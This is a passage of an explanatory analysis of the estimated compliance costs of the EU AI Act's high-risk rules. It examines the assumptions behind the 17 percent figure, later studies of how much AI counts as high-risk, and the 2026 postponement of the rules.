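Leaving out the benefits does not affect the estimates of 17 percent and €31 billion, which cover only costs. The objection does apply to CDI's conclusion that the law would harm the economy, which depends on how the costs compare with the benefits. The Commission had no good estimate of that balance either. Its impact assessment cites a forecast that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, but the forecast compares a common framework with separate national ones, so it does not measure what Europe would gain from the AI Act compared with having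 no such rules.

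## How reliable was the original estimate, and what has been learned since?

The 17.22 percent figure looks far more precise than it is. Several of the choices behind it understate the cost of compliance, at least one overstates it, and it is unclear whether others raise or lower the estimate. The table changes one input to the €29,277 calculation at a time, using alternative values that are illustrative rather than measured.

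| Change to the calculation | Compliance cost as a share of development cost |
|---|---|
| None | 17.2 percent |
| Pay is 50 percent higher | 24.2 percent |
| 20 hours of outside legal advice, at €250 to €1,600 an hour | 20.2 to 36.0 percent |
| The part-time salaries recur for five years | 47.3 percent |
| Same work, but the system costs €85,000 | 34.4 percent |
| Same work, but the system costs €340,000 | 8.6 percent |
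| Firms already do 9 percent of the work | 15.7 percent |

### Problems with the cost of a unit

The €170,000 reference value comes from price guides on the websites of web and software agencies. Renda and colleagues drew a range of $100,000 to $300,000 for a custom AI system from these guides, and one page later a range of $6,000 to $300,000. The reference value is based on $200,000, the midpoint of the first range.

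The researchers thought the exact price they assumed for an AI system, €170,000, hardly mattered, but that is true only if the experts who judged the costs really thought in percentages. Most of the estimate consists of fixed amounts, such as 343 hours of work and €5,000 of security testing, and reading the rules takes as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one. If the work stays the same, halving the price of the system doubles the percentage. The guides used for the price are too weak a source to show whether €170,000 is too high or too low, so it is unclear whether the resulting percentage is too low or too high.

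The low wages assumed in the study push the estimate down. Pay makes up 81 percent of the €29,277, including part-time salaries based on only about €64,000 for a full year. At one of the study's workshops, most experts said that the assumed rate of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The study kept that rate because the critics worked in richer economies and the total was for the whole EU. That is a fair reason not to use Munich salaries for all of Europe, but €32 is an average for everyone in the information and communication sector, and people who can test a model for robustness probably earn more than that in most countries.

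Leaving out legal fees also makes the estimate too low. Companies told the researchers they would need outside legal advice for all of the compliance work. One worry was that the AI Act would require them to keep datasets while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required them to keep as little personal data as possible. Hourly fees ranged from €250 to €1,600. At the top rate, 20 hours of advice would cost more than the entire estimate.

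The study also leaves out most start-up costs, such as training staff and buying equipment. It calls estimating these for the whole economy "almost futile" before the requirements and tests have been defined. Nor does it price delayed market entry, although it describes this as a major opportunity cost. A product earns nothing while waiting for a certificate, and the French and Dutch security certificates used for comparison take two to three months. Both omissions lower the estimate, though firms that check their own systems should have a shorter wait.

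The estimated price of an outside conformity assessment, €16,800 to €23,000, is even less reliable, because the study's own experts said that outside bodies rarely if ever examine software. These bodies lack the expertise and worry about liability if they miss a defect, and nobody can test software exhaustively. A shortage of assessors could raise the price, but most providers of high-risk AI would not need an outside assessment, so it is unclear whether the estimate overstates or understates the cost.

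A larger problem is that the study divides a cost it calls annual by a one-time development cost. If only the part-time salaries recur, compliance for a system used for five years costs about €80,500, nearly half its development cost. This affects the EU totals too. With 10 percent coverage, about 59,000 high-risk units from 2022 to 2024 would still need staff in 2025. After the business-as-usual deduction, that would add about €480 million to the study's €726 million. Some of this may already be in the total, because the forecasts measure yearly spending and a renewed subscription could count as a new unit, but the estimate is probably still too low.

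One assumption pushes the estimate strongly upward. The estimate converts market spending into AI units by assuming that developers only break even, so that sales equal development costs. Suppose a developer sells the same €50,000 program to 300 customers. Its sales of €15 million count as 88 units, with a compliance cost of €2.6 million, although only one product goes through compliance. That is reasonable if the program cost €15 million to develop. If much of the revenue pays for marketing, support and profit, the method overstates the cost, especially for software that sells widely.

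### Problems with the forecasts and the savings

The market forecasts affect the totals in euros but not the percentages. For 2025, Grand View Research's forecast implies €66.3 billion of AI investment in the EU and Allied Market Research's implies €31.7 billion. The gap is proportionally wider for 2020, the start of the forecast, when the figures are €10.7 billion and €3.5 billion, a factor of three.

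A third firm, International Data Corporation, put the world AI market at $37.5 billion for 2019 and, a year later, at $156.5 billion for 2020, an increase that growth alone can hardly explain. Renda and colleagues acknowledged that analysts define AI differently, and they took the EU's 22 percent share from figures for AI software alone. All these forecasts also predate the boom in generative AI. It is unclear whether the forecasts make the euro totals too high or too low.

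The business-as-usual savings are based on even weaker evidence. They were inferred from a 2016 index of data use, raised in line with the general spread of digital technology. But a company can use a lot of data without documenting its models or having a person oversee them. Judged by the index, hotels and restaurants would be better prepared for the AI Act than hospitals.

Most of the saving in 2025 comes from the assumption that firms learn the rules over time. Without it, compliance would cost 15.7 percent of a unit's value instead of 11 percent. The authors chose the learning rates, and under those rates, banks fully catch up with the IT industry by 2025. Firms may have learned less than this, or they may have been better prepared from the start, so here too the estimate could be too low or too high.

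### How much AI is high-risk?

Two later studies from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, classified real AI products and found higher shares than the support study's 10 percent. Neither measured the share of investment, which the calculation requires.

appliedAI's *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified 106 AI systems from a public library of business uses under the drafts of the law. It found 19 high-risk systems (18 percent), 44 low-risk ones and one that might be prohibited. It could not classify the other 42, so the high-risk share was somewhere between 18 and 58 percent, although in discussions with EU institutions most of the unclear cases looked likely to be low-risk.

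The 18 percent depends heavily on which systems were in the library. The library contained about ten systems for each business function, regardless of how much companies spend on each function. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk, making up almost half of the high-risk total. None of the 14 marketing and sales systems was clearly high-risk. A sample with more marketing tools and fewer hiring tools would have produced a lower share. The sample also left out many uses of AI inside products, where it can be high-risk because it is a safety component.

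The second study, appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* (2026), covers 628 German AI startups. The researchers collected descriptions of 2,451 uses from the companies' websites, classified them with the help of a language model and had legal experts review the results. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) were high-risk. The share for all 628 is between 23 and 34 percent, depending on how many of the other 69 are high-risk.

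The researchers concluded that the European Commission's range of 5 to 15 percent does not apply to German AI startups. But that range is a share of AI applications, while the researchers classified each company by its riskiest use, so a startup with one high-risk product and three harmless ones counted as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use, those would make up 6 percent of the 2,451 uses, which is within the Commission's range. The true share is probably higher, since some startups will have several high-risk uses, but it can't be worked out from the headline figure.

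The 25.4 percent may also overstate the share of startups that are high-risk, because the researchers did not apply Article 6(3) of the final Act. That article exempts systems on the high-risk list that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Startups are also not typical of all AI spending. Many in this sample worked in health care and transport, where high-risk uses are common. Of the 111 that built generative AI, only 14 were high-risk.

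The high-risk share of AI spending might still differ from the high-risk share of companies. The support study assumed that high-risk systems cost the same as others, and the funding data provide no evidence that they cost less. High-risk startups had raised an average of €7.2 million, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones, though a few very well-funded companies pull up both averages.

The evidence suggests that 10 percent is more likely to be too low than too high, and a share of about 20 percent is plausible. The evidence does not support a share near 100 percent, since the 2023 study's upper limit, which counts every doubtful case as high-risk, is 58 percent.

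Better guidance could narrow the range. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on May 19, 2026, after the startup study was finished. They contain general principles and examples from various sectors, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). Organisations had until June 23 to comment.

Such examples matter because small differences in use can change the classification. According to the appliedAI Institute for Europe, software that plans shifts might be low-risk if it uses expected customer numbers, but high-risk if it uses the characteristics of employees. Software that predicts when a machine will break down may be low-risk in a factory but high-risk in a wind turbine. Guidelines can settle cases like these, but they don't measure how much companies spend on low-risk and high-risk systems,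 so the Commission would still need a survey to support its percentage.

### What the share does to the total

The compliance cost as a share of all AI investment is the high-risk share multiplied by the percentage cost per high-risk unit. If companies invest €100 million in AI and €20 million of it is high-risk, a unit cost of 17.22 percent gives €3.4 million, or 3.4 percent of the total.

| Share of AI investment that is high-risk | Firms start from zero (17 percent per unit) | After the 2025 business-as-usual factor (11 percent per unit) |
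|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 20 percent | 3.4 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 35 percent | 6.0 percent | 3.8 percent |

An outside conformity assessment for every unit would roughly double the last column.

By the same formula, with 20 percent coverage, compliance would have to cost 86 percent as much as development for the law to add 17 percent to all AI investment. Compliance could cost that much if the full €29,277 recurred every year for five years. But firms do not have to repeat all of the initial reading, design and testing each year, and a fair comparison would also add five years of running costs to the €170,000.

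### The law changed, and the costs have not started

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package of changes to its digital laws. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment entered into force on July 27, less than a week before the rules for many high-risk systems were due to apply.

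For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring software, the obligations now apply from December 2, 2027, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. For AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is August 2, 2028 under the new Article 113, as Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

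No company had a legal duty to meet the high-risk requirements between 2021 and 2025. Some companies will have spent money on preparation, but the yearly compliance costs in every forecast for those years, including the support study's, did not arise on schedule.

The delay postpones these costs without cancelling them. The percentages can still serve as rough assumptions for 2028, but the euro totals cannot, because they depend on the size of the AI market in the year the rules apply. The 11 percent unit cost is also harder to defend, because it depends on firms having had several years of practice under the law. Firms have had extra years to prepare instead, and they may not learn as much from preparing as they would have from practice.

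The extra time could also make compliance cheaper. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish the technical standards that will set out how providers can comply, which it has not yet done. Renda and colleagues could not estimate start-up costs partly because there were no clear requirements and tests. Once the standards exist, firms can estimate the cost of the specific tasks they require.

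Nobody can yet have measured the cost of operating under the high-risk rules. In a 2026 report on the Act, the European Commission described its assessment as limited because so little of the law applied. The appliedAI researchers found no sign of compliance costs in startup funding, but investors may not have priced in rules that were still to come. Five years after the 2021 support study, the researchers still used its estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 for the cost to a small firm.

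DIGITALEUROPE's newer estimate of €3.3 billion a year is about 5 percent of the AI investment that the support study forecast for 2025. Under that study's assumptions, compliance costs, including conformity assessment, would reach this level if about 23 percent of AI were high-risk. That share is within the range that the newer classifications make plausible, although the two estimates may not cover the same costs.

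The EU also added obligations to the final Act for providers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies build products on. The support study did not estimate the cost of these obligations. They began to apply in August 2025, so they created some costs within CDI's five-year period. They fall on a small number of model developers, and a cost per €170,000 unit is a poor way to estimate their cost.

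Companies that provide or use AI systems must also take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning that employees understand the systems they work with, whether or not those systems are high-risk. The Commission's 2021 statement that businesses outside the high-risk category would have no costs is therefore no longer accurate, but training staff costs much less than meeting the five requirements on which the 17 percent estimate is based.
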